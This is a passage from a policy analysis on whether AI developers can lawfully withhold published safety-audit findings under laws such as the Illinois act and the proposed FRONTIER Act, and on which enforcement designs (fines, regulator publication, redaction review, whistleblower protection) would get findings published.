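In its statement supporting X, the Justice Department accused the Commission of trying to control "American engines of innovation and economic growth". In July 2026, the department also moved to intervene on xAI's side in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups, who say the company is illegally running gas turbines to power a data centre in Mississippi. Cook and Chan note that this was the first of two interventions for Musk's companies in three months. The Mississippi case is about pollution permits, so it is limited evidence about audits, but it shows that the government will take an AI developer's side against domestic critics as well as foreign regulators.

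A federal government allied with developers can do things a company can't. It can threaten the trade interests of a foreign regulator's country, support a federal law that overrides state laws, or tell a developer that a finding is too sensitive to publish. The Illinois act permits redactions to protect national security. If a federal agency said that a description of a model's hacking abilities qualified for redaction, a state attorney general would be poorly placed to dispute it, and sometimes the agency would be right.

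A developer could then be willing to cooperate but forbidden by its own government, as Chinese companies were before 2022. Raising the fine on the developer would do little good, because the government would be the one refusing. China relented because another country controlled a market that Chinese companies badly wanted. The EU has some leverage of that kind over American developers, though the US government can retaliate, and Illinois has almost no leverage over the US government.

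A government that considers frontier models strategically important has good reason to read the audits itself. It might insist on seeing every unredacted report but prefer to keep the reports from everyone else.

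## Can a developer lawfully refuse to publish?

A developer covered by the Illinois act can't withhold an audit report because it finds the report unfair or damaging. To withhold the whole report, it would have to persuade a court that the duty to publish violates the Constitution or that federal law overrides the act. It would probably fail at present, though it could keep some technical passages secret. Its least settled argument is that mandatory publication is compelled speech.

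A court could treat an audit report's findings about conduct, its technical details and the auditor's opinions quite differently. Suppose a report says that the developer left some of its internal AI agents unmonitored for four months, although it had promised in its framework to monitor them all. The report also describes in detail the flaw that caused the monitoring software to miss those agents, and it gives the auditor's opinion that the risk during those months was unacceptably high.

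### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Most disclosure laws pass this test, which lets a government make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

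The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, also applies to commercial speech. The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than is necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, a court will usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Unlike the auditor's opinion about the risk, the finding that the developer left agents unmonitored for four months fits *Zauderer* fairly well, since it is a fact that someone can check against records.

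#### How courts have narrowed the lenient test

*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* concerned the conflict minerals rule, which came from the same 2010 statute as the oil companies' payment rule. Companies had to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. If they couldn't rule it out, they had to state that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 and again in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility for a war.

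The challenge succeeded against only one phrase and the rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to file reports. But SEC staff responded by announcing that a company would need an independent audit of its report only if it chose to call a product conflict-free, which ended most of the audits.

An Illinois auditor chooses its own words, so the developer wouldn't have to repeat a government slogan. But a court that followed the Washington judges would probably not apply *Zauderer* to an audit report on a website, because the report is neither an advertisement nor a label.

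In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked part of a California social media law. The law required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges found that these reports weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. California settled the following year and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

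A compliance audit compares a developer's behaviour with a policy the developer has already written, which makes it closer to the disclosure the judges would have allowed. They rejected something more like an assessment of adequacy. The verifier in the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which almost anyone would consider a contested judgment. A requirement to publish compliance audits may therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment, although these audits are less informative.

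The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court objected that companies had to "opine on" those risks. Companies had to give the assessments to the state attorney general on request, and the law kept them confidential. Sending an audit report privately to officials may therefore not remove the constitutional problem if the law requires the developer itself to make the judgments.

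Scientific disagreement can also matter. The Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones, but it later rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is at least as controversial. This would be a good objection to a required statement that its model is dangerous, but a poor one to a finding that it skipped a test it had promised to run.

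A court in Illinois has to follow the Seventh Circuit, not the Ninth. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that required shops to put a sticker reading "18" on sexually explicit video games. The judges thought that whether a game was sexually explicit was far more a matter of opinion than whether a product contained a particular chemical.

#### xAI's case against California

The closest pending case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI sued in federal court in late 2025, citing the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

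In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Reason (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or another company's. He applied the intermediate test rather than *Zauderer* because this case had even less to do with misleading advertising than earlier ones. He found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and cautioned that xAI might still win.

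xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a ruling by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

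Some lawyers fear that a win for xAI could endanger AI transparency laws in general (Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). But a win for California wouldn't settle whether developers can refuse to publish audit findings. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers using the information to choose a model, and the people a catastrophe would harm may not be customers. An audit also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which nobody can buy. Illinois could reply that businesses choosing a supplier have good reason to care whether it keeps its safety promises.

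Under the intermediate test, Illinois could easily show a substantial interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more difficulty showing that it needed publication to serve that interest. The developer would argue that the state could read the report itself without publishing it. Illinois would need evidence that publication adds something, for example that outside experts catch weak audits that officials miss. Its position is awkward because the act gives officials no right to see the unredacted report, so the state hasn't tried the less public alternative.

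#### Whose speech is the auditor's report?

The developer could argue that the requirement forces it to distribute someone else's criticism. Its best precedent is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). The Supreme Court struck down a California regulator's order that a utility include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A plurality of the justices objected that the utility had to help spread hostile views and might feel pressure to answer them.

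Illinois could point out that the auditor signs the report, so few readers would mistake it for the company's opinion. The developer chose the auditor, whereas the utility could not choose the consumer group, and the act limits the report to specified topics. The developer can also publish a rebuttal. The state could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress penalise universities whose law schools denied military recruiters equal access, partly because hosting a recruiter doesn't imply agreement with him.

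A court would probably still treat the duty to post the report as compelled speech, because the developer has to publish it against its will. But the duty should be easier to defend because the auditor wrote the report. The summary requirement is more vulnerable, since the developer has to write the summary itself. If a court struck down only that requirement, readers would lose little, because they would still have the redacted report.

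New York's bill would be less of a problem, because the verifier would publish the summary and the developer would only have to link to it. A state could avoid most of the problem by publishing the reports itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina couldn't make professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity, but said the state could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file.

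### Trade secrets as property

A developer could also argue that publication takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property.

Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency disclose much of that data. The Court held that whether disclosure was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law had promised confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and still submitted it in exchange for the right to sell the pesticide, so it could not claim a taking. Even where disclosure was a taking,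 the remedy was compensation rather than an order to keep the data secret.

Massachusetts relied on *Monsanto* when it tried to publish what tobacco companies put in their cigarettes. A 1996 law required the companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down this part of the law as an uncompensated taking. The judges who ruled for the companies differed in their reasoning, but the lead opinion held that Massachusetts had given the companies nothing comparable to a pesticide registration, because cigarettes were already legal to sell.

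AI developers can likewise sell a model in Illinois without the state's approval, so *Reilly* would help them if the state tried to publish real trade secrets. But the act lets developers redact trade secrets, so the dispute would be over what counts as one.

In general, a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The auditor's description of the monitoring software might qualify, since a competitor could copy the parts that worked. The fact that agents went unmonitored for four months almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because although customers might leave when they heard about it, a competitor couldn't use it to build anything.

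The line isn't always this clear. Courts sometimes protect knowledge of what doesn't work as a trade secret, because it can spare a competitor an expensive mistake. A developer might argue that the failure of its monitoring method is such a secret. That argument could justify removing the method's name, but hardly the dates or the broken promise.

xAI's case suggests that judges will want specifics. Bernal accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but called the company's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI hadn't shown how its data or cleaning methods differed from its competitors' (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). It didn't help that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

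xAI does have one argument that would be weaker against Illinois. California's law covers models released before legislators passed it, so a company may have built a dataset without knowing it would have to describe it. Developers have known about the Illinois audit since 2026, and the duty doesn't begin until 2028.

Courts may be strict about what a developer can redact, but the developer can redact first and has to justify it only if somebody sues. In Illinois, the attorney general might have to sue without seeing what the developer removed.

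### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and it could remove the Illinois audit requirement altogether, but so far there is no federal law on frontier AI audits.

#### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules count as "onerous" can also lose part of their federal broadband money. The task force cannot cancel a state law itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. It has to win in court, so a developer that stopped publishing because of the order would still be breaking the Illinois act.

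According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo creating the task force listed as possible grounds for a lawsuit that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The Justice Department joined its first such case in Colorado. In April 2026, xAI sued over a state law against algorithmic discrimination, and two weeks later the department asked to intervene. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the department accused Colorado of violating the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring discrimination by race and sex. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled. The department's argument doesn't obviously apply to an audit of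 catastrophic risk, which doesn't sort people by race or sex. But the episode suggests that a lawsuit can help change a law even without a judgment.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal law impliedly preempts state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, a developer can publish an audit report in Illinois without breaking any federal rule on AI, so it is hard to see a conflict there.

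A challenge based on interstate commerce, such as a complaint that Illinois was regulating a developer's conduct in California, would also be difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Illinois act treats local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to show that the act's burdens clearly exceeded its local benefits.

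#### What Congress could do

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits or the disclosure of test results about catastrophic risk. This preemption has no expiry date, though a separate three-year limit appeared in an earlier draft of the wider AI package. The bill would require its own published audits, which in most cases would replace the Illinois report.

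The bill has two gaps, however. It would ban state rules as soon as it became law but give developers a year to hire their first federal auditor. If it became law in July 2027, a developer that Illinois would have required to undergo an audit from January 2028 could wait until July 2028 to hire an auditor.

The other gap could be permanent, because the bill would stop states from regulating any company that builds an AI model but would require federal audits only of larger companies. For example, a frontier developer might have had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. Illinois would require an audit because the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would not require one, because the developer spent less than $1 billion, but it would still stop Illinois from doing so.

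Lawyers would also argue about the word "new". Pritzker signed the Illinois act about two weeks before Obernolte introduced his bill, so the state could call its audit an existing obligation. The developer could answer that a ban on enforcing state laws would have little effect if it exempted every law already passed.

Trahan's version would instead use "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nobody knows yet who would decide which law is more protective. Illinois allows fewer grounds for redaction than the July bill, but the federal scheme lets an official review some redactions. A developer could plausibly claim that either one protects the public better.

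Neither approach looks likely to become law soon. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. They can block a bill that overrides stronger state laws. But if Trump vetoes a Democratic bill, they can't override the veto on their own, because that takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes when every member votes.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

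EU law doesn't require a developer to publish the full safety report it sends to the AI Office, so developers seldom have to refuse. The question is instead what the European Commission may release.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains under the act. This includes trade secrets and source code, but also information whose release would harm inspections, investigations or audits. That last category could cover findings about a developer's conduct. For example, the fact that agents went unmonitored is not a trade secret, but the Commission could withhold it by arguing that publishing such findings would make developers less candid with its inspectors.

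Anyone can still ask for the document under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an audit, unless there is an overriding public interest. It must also consider releasing any parts that would not cause such harm. But when asked for a platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, it presumed that the whole report was confidential.

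EU law sometimes allows publication over a company's objections. In 2020, the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release drug and veterinary study reports that two manufacturers wanted kept confidential. It held that the agency didn't have to presume the reports confidential and that a company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it. If the Commission took the same approach to AI, it could release most findings about conduct. Unlike the medicines agency, however, the Commission has so far shown little sign of wanting to publish.

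### Which argument could remove the most?

The table ranks the arguments by how much of an audit report each could keep from the public if it succeeded.

| Argument | Most it could remove | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption by Congress | The state audit itself, and for some companies any audit at all | Original bill in committee; Trahan's version would spare stronger state laws |
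| Compelled speech | The whole published report, or more plausibly the auditor's opinions and the developer's summary | No ruling yet on xAI's appeal |
| EU confidentiality | Nearly everything the Commission holds that the company hasn't published | In force |
| Trade secrets | Technical passages | In force, through the right to redact |
| The executive order alone | Nothing | No court ruling against a state AI law |

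Developers will probably use trade secrecy most, despite its low rank, because it doesn't require them to win a lawsuit first. A developer that sues over compelled speech would have to explain publicly why it doesn't want its audit read, and would probably have to publish during the case unless a judge suspended the law.

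## Which enforcement designs get findings published?

Findings are most likely to be published when the developer doesn't decide whether to publish them. A fine leaves that decision with the developer, and the fines in the Illinois act are too small to change it when publication would cost tens of millions of dollars. Larger fines would work against a developer that publishes nothing, but much less well against one that redacts the worst page of its report, because someone would first have to notice the redaction.

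### How large would the fine have to be?

Suppose a developer cares only about money. It will withhold a finding if

C > p × (F + R),

where C is the cost of publishing, p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and R is the damage to the developer's reputation from getting caught. The harm done by the finding itself belongs in C, so R covers only the extra harm of having hidden it.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. In May 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, a rate at which it takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes and $3 million in about 34. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that the rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would cut those times to about 8 and 24 minutes. Revenue isn't profit, so the fines would be a heavier burden than this comparison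 suggests, but they would still be small.

Suppose publishing would cost a developer $50 million in lost contracts and lawsuits, and it is certain to get caught if it doesn't publish. With a $3 million fine, it still saves $47 million by withholding the report, unless getting caught would do at least that much damage to its reputation. The state attorney general might argue that the missing summary, the missing report and the failure to send officials a copy were three separate violations, but that would raise the maximum for a first offender to $7 million, still far less than the cost of publishing.

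At its maximum of $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's fine would exceed the $50 million cost after 50 days and reach $365 million after a year, about 0.8% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May rate. A large developer could afford that, but few findings would be worth paying that much to withhold.

All this assumes that violations are always detected, which is reasonable when the whole report is missing. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency management agency to publish a list of registered large developers, so anyone can check which of them have posted an audit. An improper redaction is much harder to spot. If the developer had only a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh a $50 million cost.

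The fine can be smaller if a developer caught withholding findings must also publish them. It then bears the $50 million cost of publication on top of the fine, so it gains from withholding only if nobody finds out. The table shows the smallest fine that would make publishing the cheaper choice, ignoring reputation.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed if the finding stays secret | Fine needed if a court orders publication |
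|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $450 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $56 million | $6 million |
| 100% | $50 million | Almost nothing |

Court orders, which the FRONTIER Act provides for, therefore work best alongside good detection. In practice, the fine would need to be somewhat higher than the figure in the last column, because a developer may gain from delay alone if the order comes after a product launch or funding round.

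Nobody knows how much publishing a bad audit would cost an AI developer, and for many findings it may be less than $3 million. Most companies also obey most laws without comparing the cost of complying with the fine, as American hospitals did when the government had fined only two of them. The comparison applies to a company that is determined to resist and can't get the rule changed, but not to officials, who rarely pay fines themselves.

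### Let someone else publish

A developer cannot withhold a finished audit report if the auditor or a regulator publishes it. Brazil's comptroller published its audits itself, so reluctant mayors could not withhold them. The best evidence on companies comes from American workplace safety.

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. It sent them to local news outlets and trade publications, generally when the fine reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the publicity's effect. Employers fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the press releases.

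Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.4 fewer violations per inspection at those workplaces if the original fine was just above the cutoff, compared with an average of 2.3. But OSHA didn't always follow its rule for issuing press releases, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of one by only 24 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Johnson estimated that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a drop of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could be as small as a fifth. The effect was weaker but still clear up to 50 kilometres away, and it showed no sign of fading over the three years.

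Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That figure depends on there being many similar workplaces nearby. He told Safety+Health (*'Regulation by Shaming'*, 2020) that the calculation involved some assumptions, and that about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry took place within 31 miles after a release. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so publishing one AI audit is unlikely to improve compliance as much as 210 extra audits would.

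The named employers may have improved too, but the evidence is weaker. Later inspections found fewer violations at their sites, though the difference is no longer statistically clear when Johnson excludes inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

Why other employers improved may matter more for AI than how much they improved. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within ten kilometres, but it had no measurable effect in other counties. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the most likely explanation is that bad publicity strengthens workers' demands and unions help workers press them. The effect was also larger where a local newspaper was more likely to cover the story.

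Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are scarce and can easily find work at a competitor, which may give them similar leverage. If so, a published finding could hurt a developer through its staff even if its customers ignored it. This is a guess, although Johnson mentioned Google employees among the workers who use social media to publicise their employers' bad practices.

The study measures how companies respond when they expect publicity they can't stop, and many apparently fixed problems in their workplaces. The study doesn't measure how often findings get published, because OSHA made that decision itself.

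Of the AI bills, the one in the New York State Assembly comes closest to this design, because the verifier would publish the summary. But the developer could replace a verifier that annoyed it, so a verifier unsure whether a passage was too sensitive to publish would have good reason to leave it out. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the developer. This would reduce the problem, but it is harder to achieve when the developer is also the client.

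No AI law or bill discussed here would have the government publish the auditor's report. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would publish the final order. The Secretary, rather than the developer, would decide what to redact.

Opponents who can't block publication will try to influence the report before it is finished, by choosing a lenient auditor, withholding records or disputing the draft. Those with political influence can also target the publisher. OSHA issued its press releases under an agency policy, which a new administration can end without asking Congress. A statutory duty to publish would be harder to remove.

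### Keep the finding private if the company fixes it

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, uses publication as a threat. Part of each inspection report is public from the start, but criticisms of the audit firm's quality control (its systems for making sure its audits are sound) go in Part II, which is private at first. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the board publishes these criticisms if the firm doesn't address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

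If a criticism is published only when the firm fails to fix the problem, the firm can avoid publication by making a repair that also benefits the public. If publication would cost the firm $50 million and the repair would cost $10 million, the firm will fix the problem. If the repair would cost $80 million, the firm will accept publication. Fewer findings are published when the rule works, so it suits a legislature that cares more about repairs than about informing readers.

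Firms don't always make the repairs. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 Part II reports that became public between 2004 and 2012. It looked at the smaller audit firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, and found that the number of published deficiencies affected whether a firm gave up its registration. Without registration, a firm can't audit listed companies, so firms seem to have reason to take the threat of publication seriously. But the study can't measure how often that threat led firms to fix their problems, because a firm that fixed them in time never had its criticisms published.

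Readers can also misunderstand what publication means. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB explained that it was judging only whether the firm had made enough effort and progress on particular criticisms within the 12 months, not whether the firm's quality control was worse than its competitors'.

The wait can be much longer than a year, because the PCAOB has to evaluate the firm's repairs after the firm submits its evidence. The PCAOB issued a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but didn't publish the report's quality-control criticisms until October 2011.

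A firm can try to satisfy inspectors without solving the underlying problem. KPMG's staff went further by obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees, and revising the files for those audits before the inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. New York's proposed limits on hiring verifiers' staff wouldn't stop a developer from recruiting officials from the state office.

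The inspectors may also become easier to satisfy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a large fall in the deficiencies that inspectors found at the four biggest firms between 2024 and 2025. It estimates the probability of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved their audits, or the PCAOB may have changed its methods or attitude. The board publishes these deficiencies in individual audits straight away, but the same doubt would apply to its private judgments about whether a firm had fixed its quality control.

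No AI law or bill discussed here uses this rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to publish verifiers' supplemental warnings to officials. The rule would suit these warnings, and Congress could require their publication after, say, 60 days unless the verifier confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach for voluntary assessments, in which evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then check them. Twelve months would be too long for most AI findings, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

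The rule makes most sense for a security weakness that attackers could still use, since the delay protects the public as well as the company. It makes little sense for a broken promise, such as a developer's failure to monitor its agents as it said it would, because resuming the monitoring doesn't undo the failure or give readers less reason to know about it.

### Make publication a condition of doing business

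A legislature could bar a developer from selling its models until it publishes its audit. This can cost a company far more than a fine. For example, if Illinois accounted for 2% of Anthropic's revenue, losing sales there would cost the company about $940 million a year at its May revenue rate, or $2.6 million a day.

The evidence for threatening loss of market access is better than for most other threats, and it covers political as well as commercial resistance. China let American inspectors in when its largest companies stood to lose their American listings. American cities promised to publish their accounts when underwriters couldn't otherwise sell their bonds, but many broke the promise because nobody checked.

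Illinois already has the beginnings of such a rule. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, and the act doesn't require it to mention the audit. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the Agency", so the agency could perhaps ask when the developer last received an audit report and when it published it. The agency could then identify a developer that was withholding a report, probably without a new law. It could also see when a year had passed without a report, which would help because the auditor has no deadline.

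The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, however, and the act doesn't say that the state can shut down a model whose developer hasn't filed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar registration requirement with a penalty of $10,000 a day. Neither measure makes registration depend on publishing an audit.

The best defence for a developer that refuses to publish is the regulator's reluctance to impose a ban. Businesses and hospitals that rely on the developer's model would lose it overnight, and they would blame the state as much as the developer. The threat to Chinese companies was more credible because Congress had written the ban into law, with three years' warning. A state could also take a milder approach by letting the developer keep selling its existing models but blocking new releases until it published its latest audit. Customers would keep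 the models they already used, but the developer would risk falling behind its competitors.

A licence condition might also help the state in court, because the developer, like Monsanto, would be disclosing its secrets in exchange for permission to sell. But the federal government could still override the condition, and a developer with political allies there might expect it to.

### Give someone else the final say on redactions

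A developer that redacts its own report decides which findings count as secret, so it can remove ones that are merely embarrassing. It is more likely to get caught if an official reads the removed passages. Going by the earlier table, if review raised the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, and the official could get a court order to restore the passage, the fine needed to deter a concealment worth $50 million to the developer would fall from $500 million to about $6 million.

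There seems to be no published research on whether outside review reduces improper redaction. The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators the full audit reports, but it isn't clear that regulators compare them with the published versions. The case for outside review therefore rests mostly on the calculation and on the absence of any other design that deals directly with redaction.

Only the FRONTIER Act sets up a procedure for disputed redactions, and only for the largest developers. The public version of the report may also leave out information that appears in a confidential annex, as long as it describes and justifies the omission, but the dispute procedure mentions only redactions. A developer could press its verifier to put an awkward finding in the annex, then argue that officials had no redaction to review. Congress could close this gap by adding a few words to cover such omissions.

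Charnock and colleagues recommend a statement on whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. This is a simpler safeguard, and it would help a journalist or an attorney general know where to look. Illinois could require auditors to make such a statement without giving any official access to secrets.

Reviewing redactions covers only the findings that reach the report. If a developer persuaded the auditor to drop a finding from the draft, there would be no redaction to review. The reviewer could also be a political ally of the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would decide which redactions to allow, so an administration that saw frontier models as national assets could approve them all.

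### Make executives certify the report personally

A fine on the company may not deter executives who are protecting their own reputations. A legislature could require them to sign a statement that the company has published everything the law requires, and punish them personally if they know the statement is false.

American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first to stand trial under that law, blamed his subordinates for the company's fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Having to certify a report gives an executive a reason to check that it is accurate, but also a reason to keep subordinates from telling him about problems, because the crime requires knowledge.

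One case isn't much evidence, and certification may have prevented other frauds. Brown, then a board member of the PCAOB, the audit regulator, asked in a statement on quality-control standards whether audit firms' leaders should also certify that their systems worked. The board adopted a certification requirement in 2024, then postponed it by a year in 2025.

No AI law or bill discussed here requires a developer's executives to certify that they have published their audit findings properly. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act require auditors' signatures, but these don't cover what the developer later removes. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences of up to ten years, but only for people who wilfully violate an emergency order or get someone else to do so.

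Certification would be useful for redactions only if the law specified what the executive must have read. An executive can easily sign a statement that "to my knowledge, all redactions comply with the law" without opening the report. Signing would be riskier if he had to state that he had read the complete report, compared it with the public version and believed each redaction to be lawful. A political resister might still sign, especially if he expected the government not to prosecute.

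### Protect the people who know

An employee who has read both the full and redacted versions of an audit report can reveal an improper redaction without an official searching for it. Legal protection makes that employee more likely to speak, which raises the developer's chance of getting caught.

The best available evidence again comes from OSHA's press releases. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry after a release. The rise was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or involved misconduct that a whistleblower had reported, and in counties where employees had stronger legal protection. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

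The study suggests that publishing one company's failures encourages people at other companies to report theirs. It also suggests that protection helps, but the counties with stronger protection may differ in other ways. The tips it studied were about workplace hazards, which workers can often see for themselves. An improper redaction in an AI audit might be visible to only a dozen people, mostly lawyers and managers.

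In Illinois, safety staff protected by the AI act can report violations through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The AI act doesn't protect auditors, because they don't work for the developer, even though they know what is missing from the public version. Charnock and colleagues recommend protecting evaluators from retaliation by the developer and by their own organisation, and adding exceptions to their confidentiality agreements.

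A developer can weaken whistleblowing by showing the full report to so few people that anyone who leaked it would be easy to identify. Even a successful tip may not make the finding public. The Illinois act exempts protected employees' reports from public records requests. This protects the employees from exposure, but it also means that the attorney general has to act before anyone else learns what they reported. An attorney general who sided with the developer could choose not to act. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections.

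### The designs compared

In the table, "evidence" means that a similar design outside AI was observed to have an effect or to have none, and "inference" means that the entry rests on reasoning alone.

| Design | Against commercial resistance | Against political resistance | AI law or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small capped fine | Evidence: few New York employers posted hiring audits, though many may have had no duty to | Inference: weak, because officials rarely pay it themselves | Illinois, California, New York bill |
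| Large or daily fine | Evidence: more hospitals published prices after fines rose, though the fines explain only part of it | Inference: stronger, but gives opponents more reason to seek repeal | FRONTIER Act |
| Regulator publishes | Evidence: OSHA's press releases improved safety at nearby employers | Evidence: Brazil's comptroller published audits of mayors without needing their consent | FRONTIER Act, for emergency orders only |
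| Auditor publishes | Inference: strong if the auditor doesn't depend on the client | Inference: moderate, because a government can pressure the auditor | New York bill, summary only |
| Private unless unfixed | Evidence, limited: publication affected whether small audit firms stayed registered | Inference: weak if the government decides what counts as fixed | None |
| Condition of market access | Evidence: bond issuers promised to publish, but many broke the promise | Evidence: China admitted American inspectors | None tied to publishing an audit |
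| Outside ruling on redactions | Inference: strong if the reviewer reads the full text and can order its release | Inference: weak if the reviewer is an ally of the developer | FRONTIER Act, largest developers only |
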